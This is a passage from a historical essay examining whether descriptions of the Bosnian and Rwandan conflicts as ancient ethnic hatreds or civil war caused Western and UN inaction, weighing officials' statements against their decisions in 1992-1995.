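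| | Private papers | If officials learn that the killing is organised | If acting becomes cheaper or more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description causes inaction | Officials believe it and give it as a reason | They become more willing to act | Those who still believe it hold back |
| Reluctance selects the description | Officials know better, or decide on other grounds first | They keep the policy and find another reason for it | They act, and drop the description without new facts |
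| A third factor produces both | Officials believe it, but it carries little weight in the decision | They may describe the war differently, but the policy stays the same | Policy changes if the factor itself has changed, whatever officials believe |

Kaplan favours the view that reluctance came first, at least for Clinton. He suspected that the president's resolve was so weak in 1993 that he would have taken any excuse not to act. Kaplan has an interest in this view because his own work was the alleged excuse, but it may still be true. Mueller thinks that governments stayed out because they mistakenly believed in all-against-all hatred and were extremely averse to casualties. He does not try to separate the two effects, and aversion to casualties alone could explain a good deal. Belgium left Rwanda after ten of its soldiers died, and Spain withdrew from further confrontation in Bosnia after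 losing seventeen. Crawford and Lipschutz write that leaders advance the explanation that suits what they think is politically possible, which agrees with Kaplan's view. But they also write that the explanation went on to rule out later action, which makes it a cause of inaction too. Hammond, who studied the newspapers, is sceptical of causal claims of this kind.

Albania in 1997 is a useful case for the third factor, although the conflict there was not ethnic. Fraudulent investment schemes collapsed, the army disintegrated, and crowds looted its weapons. Gallagher reports that Britain and Germany wanted to let the trouble end on its own and insisted that foreign intervention would do no good. He blames old stereotypes of Albanians as wild. But the Italians had seen the same television pictures, and Italy organised a force of about 5,000, half of them Italian, because it feared drugs, weapons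 and migrants crossing the Adriatic. Most of the governments that supported a force felt exposed to the disorder in some way. France, for example, worried about migration. Denmark is far from Albania, but it had peacekeepers in the region and chaired the European security organisation that was handling the crisis. Exposure explains better than stereotypes do which governments acted, though stereotypes may have made it easier for the others to refuse.

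An explanation that begins as an excuse for inaction can later become a sincere reason for it. A minister may blame ancient hatreds without much believing in them. If his colleagues, allies and voters believe him, they will expect intervention to fail, and a later government that wants to act will have to change their minds first.

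## What officials said and did about Bosnia

American officials usually spoke of centuries-old feuds in Bosnia when they were already reluctant to fight, and often in statements that also blamed the Serbs. This timing is mostly evidence against the claim that belief in ancient hatreds kept Western governments out of Bosnia, because officials would have needed to hold that belief before they decided against using force.

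### The Bush administration, 1992

The first President Bush refused to use American force in Bosnia for any purpose and left the Europeans to lead, according to a history of American policy by a former member of Clinton's National Security Council staff (Daalder, *The Problem from Hell*, 2016). Bush had to defend this in August 1992, when reports of the Serb-run camps caused an outcry. On 6 August he said that "aggressors and extremists" were deliberately murdering civilians in "a vile policy, of ethnic cleansing", which implied that they should be stopped. In the next paragraph of his remarks he called the war "a complex, convoluted conflict that grows out of age-old animosities", which suggested that stopping them would be very hard (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992).

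Two days later Bush discussed Bosnia with Lawrence Eagleburger, soon to be acting secretary of state, and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference in Kennebunkport, Maine*, 1992). Bush told reporters he was not certain that air strikes or ground troops would solve the problem. He also rejected lifting the arms embargo, saying, "I don't think the area needs more arms" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1992). Eagleburger and Scowcroft had both served at the American embassy in Belgrade, so ignorance of the country is unlikely to explain their caution.

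Secretary of State Eagleburger gave a very different account on 16 December, after Bush had lost the election, describing the violence as organised killing. In Geneva he named Slobodan Milošević, Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić as leaders who would have to answer for their forces' crimes, and warned that "a second Nuremberg awaits the practitioners of ethnic cleansing". The text is in a collection of dated official statements attached to *The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide* (Johnson 1994). Richard Johnson was a State Department officer and a critic of the policy, and Representative Frank McCloskey had the paper printed in the Congressional Record. Johnson found that the speech had not led to any instruction to the department or the CIA to build cases against the three men. Later that month Bush threatened Serbia with force over Kosovo, not Bosnia.

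### From campaign promise to "lift and strike"

On 26 July 1992 Bill Clinton's campaign called for air strikes to deter attacks on relief agencies, and some weeks later Clinton suggested lifting the embargo for the Bosnian government. In *To Bomb Or Not To Bomb*, Binder (1993) described the air-strike proposal as a way to embarrass Bush that had since caused trouble for its author.

The mismatch between words and policy continued after Clinton took office. On 10 February 1993 his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, said that "bold tyrants and fearful minorities" were watching to see whether the world would tolerate ethnic cleansing. He announced an envoy, more aid, tighter sanctions and enforcement of the ban on military flights, but not air strikes or an end to the arms embargo. Christopher admitted in his memoirs that this rhetoric was "well ahead of our policy".

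The presence of neutral peacekeepers became a reason not to bomb the Serb forces, who were causing much of the suffering in Bosnia. Early in 1993, UNPROFOR had nearly 9,000 troops there, many of them British or French, to protect aid convoys. They were lightly armed and scattered, so Serb forces could easily retaliate against them for any bombing. Britain and France would therefore agree to bombing only if the United States sent troops to share the danger, which Clinton would not do.

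In March 1993 the Bosnian Serbs attacked Srebrenica, and Clinton's advisers narrowed the choice to two plans. The first, "lift and strike", was to lift the arms embargo so that the Bosnian government could arm itself, and to bomb Serb forces if they tried to exploit their advantage before the weapons arrived. The second was to arrange a ceasefire and protect the besieged Muslim towns. The first plan faced serious military objections. The Serbs might overrun the government's army before it could rearm, and pilots would soon run out of worthwhile targets. The air force's chief of staff thought bombing alone could force the Serbs to submit, but General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed it would also take substantial ground forces.

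Christopher's description of Bosnia as "the problem from hell" dates from the same spring. Daalder cites a House hearing in 1993, while other accounts trace the phrase to a television interview on 28 March. If the March date is right, Clinton chose lift and strike five weeks later with Christopher's support, so Christopher evidently thought that such a problem might still call for bombing.

The table below lists what officials said alongside what they decided, drawing on Johnson's collection and Daalder's history. All dates are in 1993.

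| Date | What officials said | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Clinton says ethnic groups in the area "lived side by side for so long together" | He is still reviewing the options |
| 1 May | Christopher speaks of "deep historic roots" and of "Serbian aggression" | Clinton chooses lift and strike and sends Christopher to consult the allies |
| 6 May | Clinton condemns "savage and cynical ethnic cleansing" and wants to confine "centuries-old" enmities | The Security Council adds five towns to Srebrenica as safe areas |
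| About 8 May | Christopher reports that only "the raw power approach" will move the allies | None of Clinton's advisers supports using it |
| 14 May | Clinton calls the war "both a civil war and a war of aggression" | Lift and strike is "still on the table", but only in name |
| 18 May | Christopher tells Congress of "atrocities on all sides" | There is no new decision |
| 22 May | | The United States and four other powers agree to protect the safe areas and contain the war |
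| 25 May | Christopher calls Bosnia "a quagmire" and "a morass" | He limits the use of American force to protecting UN troops |

Clinton's language became more pessimistic over these weeks, but he never settled on one description. In his speech on 6 May, he spoke of centuries-old enmities but also said that Serbia had violated an international border. The White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Warren Christopher* (1993) shows that Christopher had mentioned historic roots on the same day he announced a move towards military action.

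### Did *Balkan Ghosts* change Clinton's mind?

In *On the Edge* (1994), the journalist Elizabeth Drew reported the best-known explanation for Clinton's retreat. While Christopher was in Europe, Clinton met troops returning from Somalia, then took Powell and Les Aspin, the defence secretary, aside and told them about Robert Kaplan's *Balkan Ghosts*, which he had been reading. Aspin concluded that the president was "going south on lift and strike" and telephoned other senior officials to warn them.

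The story therefore rests on Aspin's interpretation of a conversation with Clinton. He was the only senior adviser who had opposed lift and strike on 1 May, which may have made him quick to notice doubts in others. But he heard Clinton directly, and his alarm suggests that he thought the change was real.

Clinton had plenty of other reasons for second thoughts that week. Daalder lists several:

- The Bosnian Serbs had announced that they would sign the Vance-Owen plan if their assembly and people approved. This was a ploy, but it gave the allies an excuse to wait.
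- Britain and France had already made clear that they opposed lifting the embargo.
- Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had told Clinton privately that he could not accept military action while peace talks continued.
- On 3 May the historian Arthur Schlesinger warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that Bosnia could ruin Clinton's domestic programme, as Vietnam had ruined Lyndon Johnson's.

Christopher also made a weak case for lift and strike. Clinton had told him to ask for support rather than demand it, and in London he began by saying he was in "a listening mode". He called the plan the "least worst" option and said it could not change the course of the war. One senior official explained the strategy to Drew as "Let's not make it our quagmire".

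Some observers doubted that Clinton had ever meant to carry out the plan. The National Interest's *America and Bosnia* compared him with President Eisenhower, who in 1954 had insisted on agreement from Congress and the allies to kill a plan to intervene in Vietnam. There is no direct evidence that Clinton was copying him, but Clinton sought consent from governments that had repeatedly refused it, so he cannot have been very determined to act.

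In *After 'Balkan Ghosts'*, published in the Washington Examiner, Kaplan, who favoured intervention, replied to the story. He wrote that he had publicly supported lift and strike since "the first half of 1993", so he may have spoken out before or after the week in question. He thought it would be frightening if a president had relied on a travel book for a military decision, and suspected that the book supplied "handy ammunition whenever inaction is the policy".

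Kaplan's suspicion fits the order of events better than the popular story does. On 1 April, a month before the conversation with Aspin, Clinton told newspaper editors that Hitler had been unable to subdue Yugoslavia entirely even with hundreds of thousands of men there. If the book convinced him that nothing could be done, the effect was brief, because in July, shocked by pictures from Sarajevo, he asked for military options including ground troops. The book probably did not decide the matter, but it may well have deepened his doubts and given him words for them, since in Johnson's collection he first speaks of centuries of enmity on 6 May, and again on 14 May.

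### Christopher's testimony and the dissent inside his department

Christopher testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 18 May, after coming home without allied support. He said the moral case was complicated because there were "atrocities on all sides". He added that the Holocaust was different, since he had "never heard of any genocide by the Jews against the German people".

Later in the hearing, Christopher agreed with McCloskey that "the principal fault lies with the Bosnian Serbs", and he called some of the conduct in Bosnia "tantamount to genocide". He used the crimes of all three sides to explain why the United States could do so little about the worst offender, but he did not claim that the sides were equally guilty. The Los Angeles Times report *All Sides Share Guilt in Bosnia, Christopher Says* suggested that he might be preparing the public for a decision not to intervene,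 and said officials feared that a comparison with the Nazis could force them to act.

The testimony defended a retreat that had already begun, since lift and strike had collapsed about ten days earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard Facts in the Balkans* later treated the testimony as the basis of American policy, which places it too early in the sequence of events.

Christopher's own experts disagreed with him. Johnson reports that several were "flabbergasted", and that the testimony bore no relation to the consensus in the department. One official told Johnson that late on 17 May Christopher's office had urgently asked the Human Rights Bureau for information only about atrocities by Bosnian Muslims. After the hearing, the bureau's acting head sent Christopher a memo pointing out that Serb forces had committed the vast majority of the war crimes. Only one unnamed official described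 the request, but if the account is true, the secretary's staff were looking for evidence to support a conclusion.

Diplomats had been protesting for months. In December 1992 three who had worked on Yugoslavia used the dissent channel, a formal route for challenging policy, to argue that Milošević was engaged in genocide. In April 1993 twelve diplomats signed a letter to Christopher calling for military intervention, and someone leaked it to the *New York Times*. George Kenney resigned in August 1992, and Marshall Harris, Steve Walker and Jon Western followed a year later. In an oral history held by the Library of Congress, another official remembered reaching "a new low point" in July 1993, when Sarajevo was close to starvation and Christopher said the United States was doing all it could consistent with its interests.

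The dissenters wanted the department to use the word "genocide". On 2 April Harris drafted a statement that ethnic cleansing included acts meeting the international definition of genocide. All the relevant bureaus approved it, but the department never issued it. In October Christopher approved a letter to McCloskey with similar wording, then withdrew his approval after McCloskey called on him to resign. The department finally gave Congress its answer in writing in mid-November, with little publicity.

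Johnson concluded that senior officials knew Serb leaders were committing genocide but would not say so because it would increase the pressure to act. He interviewed sixteen current and former State Department employees, but he was involved in the dispute himself, and Harris, one of his main sources, worked for McCloskey by then. Some officials also gave him a reasonable legal ground for caution, which was that they were unsure whether Serb leaders intended to destroy the Muslims or drive them out. International judges later acquitted Karadžić and Mladić of genocide charges covering 1992 on that question of intent.

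The legal doubt does not explain why the department made so little effort to resolve it. Johnson found that the White House had never ordered a study of whether there was a good case against Milošević. The department assigned an officer with no background in the Balkans and an intern just out of college to compile its war-crimes submissions to the UN. Officials also did not need to prove genocide to know that the killing was organised, because their own bureaus had told them so.

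Some of the reasons officials gave in private had nothing to do with Bosnia's history. On 28 April 1993, three days before Clinton chose lift and strike, Johnson attended a State Department lunch for Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor. Wiesel argued that the camps obliged outsiders to intervene. In Johnson's account, two officials replied without mentioning ancient hatreds. Peter Tarnoff, the under secretary for political affairs, agreed with Wiesel's point but said that failure in Bosnia would destroy Clinton's presidency. Timothy Wirth, the department's counselor, said that the survival of the "fragile liberal coalition" Clinton represented was an even higher moral stake.

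The administration also changed its account of American interests. Time quotes Clinton as saying on 1 April that the country has "a national interest in limiting ethnic cleansing". By early June, Christopher was saying that Bosnia did not involve vital American interests. Ethnic cleansing had not eased in those two months, but the plan to act against it had failed.

Critics often cite Somalia as another reason. The New Republic's *Beyond Words*, written after Srebrenica fell, argued that Clinton's advisers had projected the lessons of Mogadishu onto the Balkans. This may be true of later decisions, but Clinton backed away from lift and strike in May 1993, five months before eighteen American soldiers died in the battle in Mogadishu.

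### Britain, the mediators and the United Nations

British ministers also began with tough language. In August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, said anyone who expected the world to accept the seizure of territory would be "shown to be wrong". In September he reported general agreement that Bosnia's neighbours should not partition it (both quoted in The Independent). On 8 August John Major, the prime minister, said Britain was examining "a series of options" with the Americans and the French, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Comments on Bosnia* (1992). Ten days later his government offered up to 1,800 troops to escort aid.

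From then on, Britain had soldiers to protect. Hurd opposed lifting the embargo, arguing that more weapons would mean more fighting. In June 1993, when the allies had already rejected lift and strike, Major told the House of Commons that the Soviet collapse had removed the discipline that kept Yugoslavia's ancient hatreds in check. This was poor history, because Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow in 1948. Meyer (2002), in *U.S. Policy Toward the Former Yugoslavia*, describes it as a communist state that Moscow "could not control".

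Lord Owen, the European mediator, fits the theory even less well, because he described the war as the work of leaders and still spent years trying to divide Bosnia by agreement. He had called for air strikes in the summer of 1992, before his appointment. As a mediator he negotiated with the men responsible, and by the end of the year he was warning people in Sarajevo not to dream of a Western rescue. But he did not think the war was beyond anyone's control. In a 1994 memo to European ministers he called Milošević the key, adding, "He understands power", and recommended threatening him with further measures if he failed to put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs.

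Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, had another argument for restraint. When he visited Sarajevo on 31 December 1992, he told residents that he could name ten places that were worse off. He had complained earlier that the Security Council was giving Yugoslavia attention that it denied to Somalia. His argument concerned how to ration a limited number of troops, so a person could make it while fully accepting that Serb forces were murdering civilians.

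In June 1993, UN military planners estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council authorised 7,600. The United States offered aircraft but no soldiers, and Clinton said he would not send troops into "a shooting gallery". In August, NATO agreed to threaten air strikes if the strangulation of Sarajevo continued, but under a "dual-key" arrangement both NATO and the UN had to approve any strikes. Britain and France, which were influential in the UN command, could therefore support air power in NATO while restraining its use through the UN.

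### What changed in 1994 and 1995

Early 1994 provides the best evidence that officials could change policy without changing how they described the war. On 24 January Clinton said he did not think outsiders had "the capacity to stop people within the nation from their civil war" until those people decided to stop. On 4 February Christopher sent him a paper that proposed threatening air strikes and taking the lead in negotiations. The next day a shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. NATO gave the Serbs until 21 February to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or place them under UN control. They largely complied in less than two weeks, which suggests that outside pressure could affect a war attributed to centuries of hatred.

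In April Christopher publicly dropped the civil-war description. According to a Reuters report, *Bosnia more than just 'civil war'* (1994), he called the war an aggression and said that "even a cautious secretary of state" had to press for a robust position. If the description had been holding policy back, dropping it should have made the administration bolder.

By November the Clinton administration had given up the threat of force. When the Serbs attacked the safe area of Bihać, NATO bombed an airfield and some missile sites, and the Serbs blockaded or detained some 250 peacekeepers. Britain and France threatened to withdraw their troops if the Americans insisted on heavier bombing. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, told him that "the stick of military pressure is no longer viable". Although the president's advisers knew who the aggressor was, they agreed that NATO mattered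 more than Bosnia and gave in to their allies.

New information did not change officials' policy. It was still containment in March 1995, when the CIA's estimate of how much of the ethnic cleansing Serbs had carried out became public.

By summer, staying out of Bosnia had become harder for the United States. In late May, after more NATO raids, the Bosnian Serbs took more than 350 peacekeepers hostage, and the allies began to talk seriously about withdrawing. Clinton had promised that American troops would help them leave. On 8 June the diplomat Richard Holbrooke asked the Pentagon to brief him on the NATO withdrawal plan, a classified document of 1,500 pages. According to The New York Review of Books, NATO would have to start withdrawing by late summer to finish before winter. Clinton, who was about to run for re-election, now faced the prospect of sending some 20,000 soldiers to Bosnia to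 cover a retreat.

Clinton could not easily let Congress settle the matter by lifting the arms embargo. Hina reported that Christopher had warned the House in January that lifting it without the allies would drive out UNPROFOR and "Americanize" the war. After Srebrenica fell in July, the Senate voted by a large majority to lift the embargo anyway.

At the same time, using force became less risky. In July the allies agreed to bomb heavily if Goražde was attacked, and took the decision away from the UN's civilian officials. Commanders moved peacekeepers out of places where the Serbs could seize them. In early August Croatia's army defeated the Serbs in the Krajina. Another shell hit a Sarajevo market on 28 August, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign two days later.

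Clinton was still blaming ancient hatreds on 5 June, twelve weeks before the bombing, when he said in a television interview that the enmities in Bosnia went back five hundred years, or by some accounts almost a thousand. His administration had already called the war more than a civil war sixteen months before it acted. Neither statement helps much to explain the timing of the intervention, but the withdrawal plan, the shock of Srebrenica and the Croatian victory all do.

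Meyer, who taught at the National Defense University, objects to the new description as well as the old one. He thinks the administration wanted to be decisive from mid-1994 and found it easier to pick "one guilty party in a complicated situation". He points out that it endorsed the Croatian offensive in the Krajina even though the offensive involved ethnic cleansing of Serbs. He is right that governments can simplify in order to act as well as to avoid acting. But his dates are too neat, since Eagleburger had blamed Serb leaders in 1992 and the administration was still indecisive in November 1994. The evidence from Prijedor and elsewhere also supported putting most of the blame on the Serb side, however Clinton used it.

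### Motive in archives, memoirs and a late apology

Historians can now check much of this against official papers. The CIA's *Bosnia, Intelligence, and the Clinton Presidency* (2013) accompanied the release of more than 300 declassified documents connected with the government's Balkan Task Force. Historians can use such papers to establish what analysts told the president's advisers and when, and so whether officials knew better than they said. The papers are less useful for discovering which of several good reasons persuaded a president, because politicians rarely write down that they are protecting their domestic programme. Historians know of Tarnoff's remark because a dissenter happened to be at the lunch.

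Memoirists do discuss motives, but they write knowing how the war ended. Christopher's admission about his rhetoric is fairly credible because it reflects badly on him. Powell complains in his memoir that the new team's meetings wandered like "graduate-student bull sessions". That may be accurate, but he had been the most prominent sceptic there. The officials who talked to Drew were still defending themselves and blaming colleagues.

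Clinton disowned the ancient-hatreds description on 13 May 1999. He told veterans that some people saw Balkan conflicts as the inevitable result of centuries-old animosity, that he had "been guilty of saying that on an occasion or two", and that he regretted it "more than I can say" (White House, *Remarks by the President to Veterans Groups on Kosovo*, 1999). After six years of reading Balkan history, he thought that the region's peoples had usually lived together without violence on this scale, and that political leaders caused such slaughter when it suited them. He also accepted the critics' main charge, that people used this oversimplification to "justify looking away".

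Clinton's aide Sidney Blumenthal gives a similar account in Washington Monthly's *Clinton's War* (2003). Blumenthal writes that Clinton had been "captivated" by the idea of eternal antagonisms until he came to see Milošević as a politician, though an evil one. Both men may be right that Clinton once sincerely held this belief. But he made his apology seven weeks into NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, when he needed Americans to believe that a leader had caused the violence and that force could stop him.

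## What officials said and did about Rwanda

The civil-war description affected policy more directly in Rwanda than in Bosnia. Many diplomats at the UN treated the massacres as a by-product of the war between the army and the RPF, so they spent the first weeks trying to arrange a ceasefire and saw little use for peacekeepers without one. But the American officials who first wanted the peacekeepers out had other reasons, and their embassy had told them early on that the killers were hunting down Tutsi.

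### What the peacekeepers and embassies reported

The Security Council had set up UNAMIR under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, so its soldiers were in Rwanda by consent, to monitor a peace agreement. They did not have a Chapter VII mandate, which would have allowed them to fight to impose the Council's decisions. In March 1994 UNAMIR had 2,539 troops and observers, most of them from Bangladesh, Ghana and Belgium. A Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, commanded them, and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, a former foreign minister of Cameroon, headed the mission.

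The UN was warned nearly three months before the genocide began. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of its force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to exterminate Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons and told him to take the matter to President Habyarimana, whose supporters were receiving arms. The UN's Carlsson inquiry (1999) found that nobody had informed the Security Council. According to Human Rights Watch, a CIA analyst predicted that same month that as many as half a million people might die if the war resumed.

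Joyce Leader, the deputy head of the American embassy in Kigali, began getting calls for help on the night of 6 April. She recalled that by the next morning it was clear that people were systematically killing Tutsi in one neighbourhood after another, and she was reporting to Washington by telephone. She was speaking at a 2014 conference in The Hague, transcribed in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Failure to Protect*, and hindsight may have made her account clearer. But documents from the time support it. On 8 April Dallaire and Booh-Booh cabled New York about a "very well planned, organized, deliberate and conducted campaign of terror", begun mainly by the Presidential Guard, and listed Tutsi among the victims. On 12 April an American cable relayed a Rwandan colonel's account of who was driving the killing and his plea for outsiders to intervene.

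Others took longer to understand. *Early Warning and Conflict Management* (Adelman and Suhrke, 1996), a study commissioned by aid donors, concluded that on 7 April Dallaire knew of a coup and of civilian deaths but did not recognise a genocide. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador to the UN, had known of Rwanda only through stamp collecting, and said he learned nothing about the killing for a week. On 12 April Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, reported that "relative calm has descended on Kigali". She suggested using the lull to evacuate most of the peacekeepers and leave a "skeletal staff".

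### Why Washington wanted the peacekeepers to leave

Richard Clarke, who handled peacekeeping on the National Security Council staff, proposed ending the UN mission in Rwanda on 9 April, three days into the killing. He wrote in an email that officials were always talking about terminating UN forces that did not work, and that "few could be as clearly not working" as this one. The email is among the White House papers in the National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015). In these papers, the officials who favoured withdrawal argued mostly about the future of peacekeeping and said little about Rwanda's history.

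Clarke had been sceptical from the start, hinting in September 1993 that Rwanda might prove the United States could refuse a new peacekeeping operation. The United States accepted UNAMIR mainly because France might otherwise have withdrawn its troops from Somalia. After the battle in Mogadishu that October, Congress and the Pentagon turned further against such missions. Clinton's staff drew up strict conditions for supporting them in Presidential Decision Directive 25. Clinton did not sign it until May 1994, but John Shattuck, then the State Department's human rights chief, said officials were already following it in April.

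Belgium gave the Americans a stronger argument for withdrawal, but it was not the original cause of their position. On 8 April, the day after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Belgian foreign minister, Willy Claes, was still asking for a broader UN mandate. His ambassador in New York replied that the Security Council would not agree. On 12 April the Belgian government decided to bring its soldiers home, and it then lobbied for the rest of the UN force to leave too. New Zealand's diplomats had already reported on 11 April that their American colleagues increasingly thought withdrawal might be necessary, according to the National Security Archive's *Inside the UN Security Council* (2014).

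Britain doubted that the UN could achieve much in Rwanda, but did not want it to leave altogether. On 13 April its UN ambassador, Sir David Hannay, complained that the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, had offered no option between a Somalia-style operation and withdrawal. The next day he argued that protecting civilians was "simply not achievable" with the resources available.

On 15 April the State Department told its diplomats in New York to give "the highest priority to the complete and orderly withdrawal of all UNAMIR personnel" (*Talking points on UNAMIR withdrawal*, 1994). Nigeria and other non-aligned members objected, and within hours Albright had persuaded Washington to accept a small remaining force. She told Hannay that the Belgians had convinced her government. She also said that if things went wrong in Rwanda, there might be no chance of American support for more peacekeeping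 elsewhere in Africa. An official could hold that view even while correctly understanding who was killing whom.

Prudence Bushnell, who ran day-to-day Rwanda policy at the State Department, said twenty years after the genocide that her colleagues had never wanted a mission in Rwanda, and that the Rwandan president's death and the Belgian withdrawal "gave us the excuse we needed to pull the plug". Her admission is credible because it embarrasses her own department. Emails from the time also suggest that the danger to civilians had little influence on decisions. On 19 April 1994, Eric Schwartz of the National Security Council staff passed on a warning from Human Rights Watch that perhaps 25,000 Rwandans under the protection of UNAMIR, the UN peacekeeping force, would become victims of genocide if it left. He asked two colleagues whether this was true and whether it had been a factor in high-level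 decisions.

### The options of 20 April

By then the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was about to give the Council three options:

- Reinforce UNAMIR immediately with several thousand more troops, perhaps under Chapter VII, so that it could coerce both armies into a ceasefire and try to end the killing.
- Cut it to about 270, who would mediate between the two sides and help relief work to resume when they could.
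- Withdraw completely. Boutros-Ghali did not favour this, because he thought the cost in lives could be very severe.

His account of events in the same report bore little resemblance to what his own mission had told New York twelve days earlier.

| | UNAMIR's cable, 8 April | The Secretary-General's report, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Who began the killing | Principally the Presidential Guard, in a planned campaign | "Unruly members of the Presidential Guard" |
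| Who was dying | Opposition leaders, Tutsi and other civilians | Ministers, peacekeepers and others, with no mention of an organised murder of Tutsi |
| What the RPF was doing | Fighting the Presidential Guard after coming under attack | Breaking out of its compound and engaging government troops |
| What needed doing | The mission asks whether its mandate is still valid | "The most urgent task" is a ceasefire |

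Describing the violence as a civil war affected the decision by limiting the options put to the Council. Adelman and Suhrke found that the Secretariat always presented reinforcement as an enforcement operation between two armies. That would require a large, heavily armed force, and no government had offered one. The Council never received the smaller option of keeping the troops already in Kigali to guard civilians. Dallaire's officers had recommended something close to this on the eve of the vote. Their first choice was to stay on at their current strength without the Belgians, around 1,200 troops by Adelman and Suhrke's estimate.

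The peacekeepers were already protecting civilians. Estimates of how many people sheltered with them in a stadium, hotels and a hospital range from 20,000 to 30,000. Boutros-Ghali did not mention these efforts, although both the Council and his staff had discussed them. On 13 April Iqbal Riza, a senior peacekeeping official, had raised the protection of civilians with the Council but questioned whether peacekeepers should be doing it.

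On 21 April the Security Council passed Resolution 912, which cut UNAMIR to 270 personnel. Council members described a civil war accompanied by "mindless violence". The non-aligned members voted for the resolution despite their doubts.

Participants still disagree about where the figure of 270 came from. Hannay said that the Council had only recognised the reduction already caused by the departure of the Belgian and Bangladeshi contingents. But Henry Anyidoho, UNAMIR's Ghanaian deputy commander, pointed out that 800 Ghanaians were still there and had no plans to leave. Dallaire and Riza traced the number to headquarters, where officials wanted the minimum needed to guard a political office. Colin Keating of New Zealand, who chaired the Council that month and negotiated the resolution, said that 270 was the only number the Americans would accept. Hannay's version is the weakest, because the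 Council could have left the authorised strength unchanged even with fewer soldiers in place. About 500 soldiers stayed anyway, in breach of the resolution.

### Why a ceasefire would not have stopped the massacres

In its report to the United Nations, the Carlsson inquiry concluded that UN officials had kept treating the violence as a broken ceasefire for negotiators to restore, when a genocide was taking place alongside the fighting. The inquiry called this "a costly error of judgment" and blamed the Secretariat, UNAMIR's leaders and the members of the Security Council. It found it disturbing that officials who met the interim government, which ran the country after Habyarimana's death, had pressed for a ceasefire more than they had expressed outrage at the massacres.

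Most of the killing took place away from the front, so militiamen at a roadblock could have kept checking identity cards and killing Tutsi without breaking a ceasefire. A truce might even have helped the killers. The RPF's thousand or so soldiers in Kigali drew some government troops away from attacks on civilians, and a truce would have freed those troops to resume them. It would also have stopped the RPF's advance, which was the main way people outside the UN's few posts were being rescued.

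Negotiators could not get a ceasefire because neither side would stop first. Government commanders told Dallaire they were too busy fighting the RPF to end the massacres. He said he kept pushing for a ceasefire because of this deadlock, and that only a stronger force could have broken it. Human Rights Watch reports that he thought a ceasefire was unattainable and clearly less important than ending the killing, but that UN headquarters had told him to concentrate on it.

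Mediators seeking a ceasefire also wanted to look neutral, so they avoided condemning one side's crimes. The United States and other governments passed up measures that needed no troops. They never jointly warned in public that a government guilty of genocide would get no more aid, although Rwandan officials at every level depended on foreign money. American lawyers advised against jamming the radio station that was directing killers to their victims. On 30 April Clinton broadcast a one-minute message to Rwandans about their common humanity. The historian Alison Des Forges, in her Human Rights Watch chapter *Acknowledging Genocide*, judged it so mild that it may have done more harm than good.

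Adelman and Suhrke thought a ceasefire might have strengthened moderate officers and eased the fear and rage that spread among Hutu as the RPF advanced. General Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff, told a UN investigator that the government would stop the killings once the RPF agreed to a ceasefire. If he meant it, a truce could have saved lives. But his promise also implied that the authorities could stop the killing when they chose, which gave outside officials good reason to threaten those authorities instead of waiting for a truce.

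### Who supplied the description

Rwanda had begun a two-year term on the Security Council in January 1994, so its ambassador, Jean-Damascène Bizimana, sat in the private meetings where the other fourteen members discussed what his government was doing. On 30 April he helped persuade non-aligned members to keep the word "genocide" out of a statement, as Hannay reported to London. In May, Rwanda's foreign minister told the UN that centuries of hatred were to blame for the violence. He also claimed that the killing had ended except where the army was still fighting the RPF, which would have made the remaining killing part of the war. Only five Council members answered him sharply.

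The French government had its own reasons for accepting this account. In January 1991 President François Mitterrand told his cabinet that it was "not normal that the Tutsi minority wants to impose its rule" on the Hutu majority, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), a summary of the Hague conference. He also saw the RPF as a tool of English-speaking Uganda.

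President Emmanuel Macron later appointed a commission of historians, under Vincent Duclert, to examine the French archives. In its 2021 report, the Duclert commission concluded that French leaders had seen Rwanda as divided between a Hutu ally, Habyarimana, and an "Ugando-Tutsi" enemy. They continued to treat the RPF as the main threat during the genocide and were slow to break with the interim government. The commission found that superiors had ignored or sidelined officials who questioned this view. It concluded that France bore "heavy and damning" responsibility, but found no evidence in the archives of complicity, in the sense of a wish to help carry out the genocide.

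France intervened despite the ethnic description. Mitterrand sent troops in 1990 and used the idea of a Hutu majority to justify supporting its government. That October, his diplomats were already warning that the RPF's invasion might lead to the physical elimination of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi.

UN officials described the killing in Rwanda as civil war largely out of habit. Michael Barnett, an American political scientist who worked at the US mission to the UN in 1994, argues in *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002) that peacekeeping officials had learned a set of rules: a force needs the consent of both sides, stays neutral, and should not remain where there is no peace to keep. They understood Rwanda in terms of the Arusha accords, so they saw the killing as the collapse of an agreement between two parties, and their rules favored withdrawal. Many of them thought this was the responsible choice,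 since another disaster after Somalia might have ruined peacekeeping altogether. Barnett admits that he agreed with them at the time.

Belgium's prime minister, Jean-Luc Dehaene, reasoned similarly. His ambassador to Rwanda, Johan Swinnen, came home in April and urged him to preserve UNAMIR as a deterrent. Swinnen recalled Dehaene replying that the peace agreement had collapsed, so there was nothing left to monitor, and that only a stronger Chapter VII mandate could justify staying.

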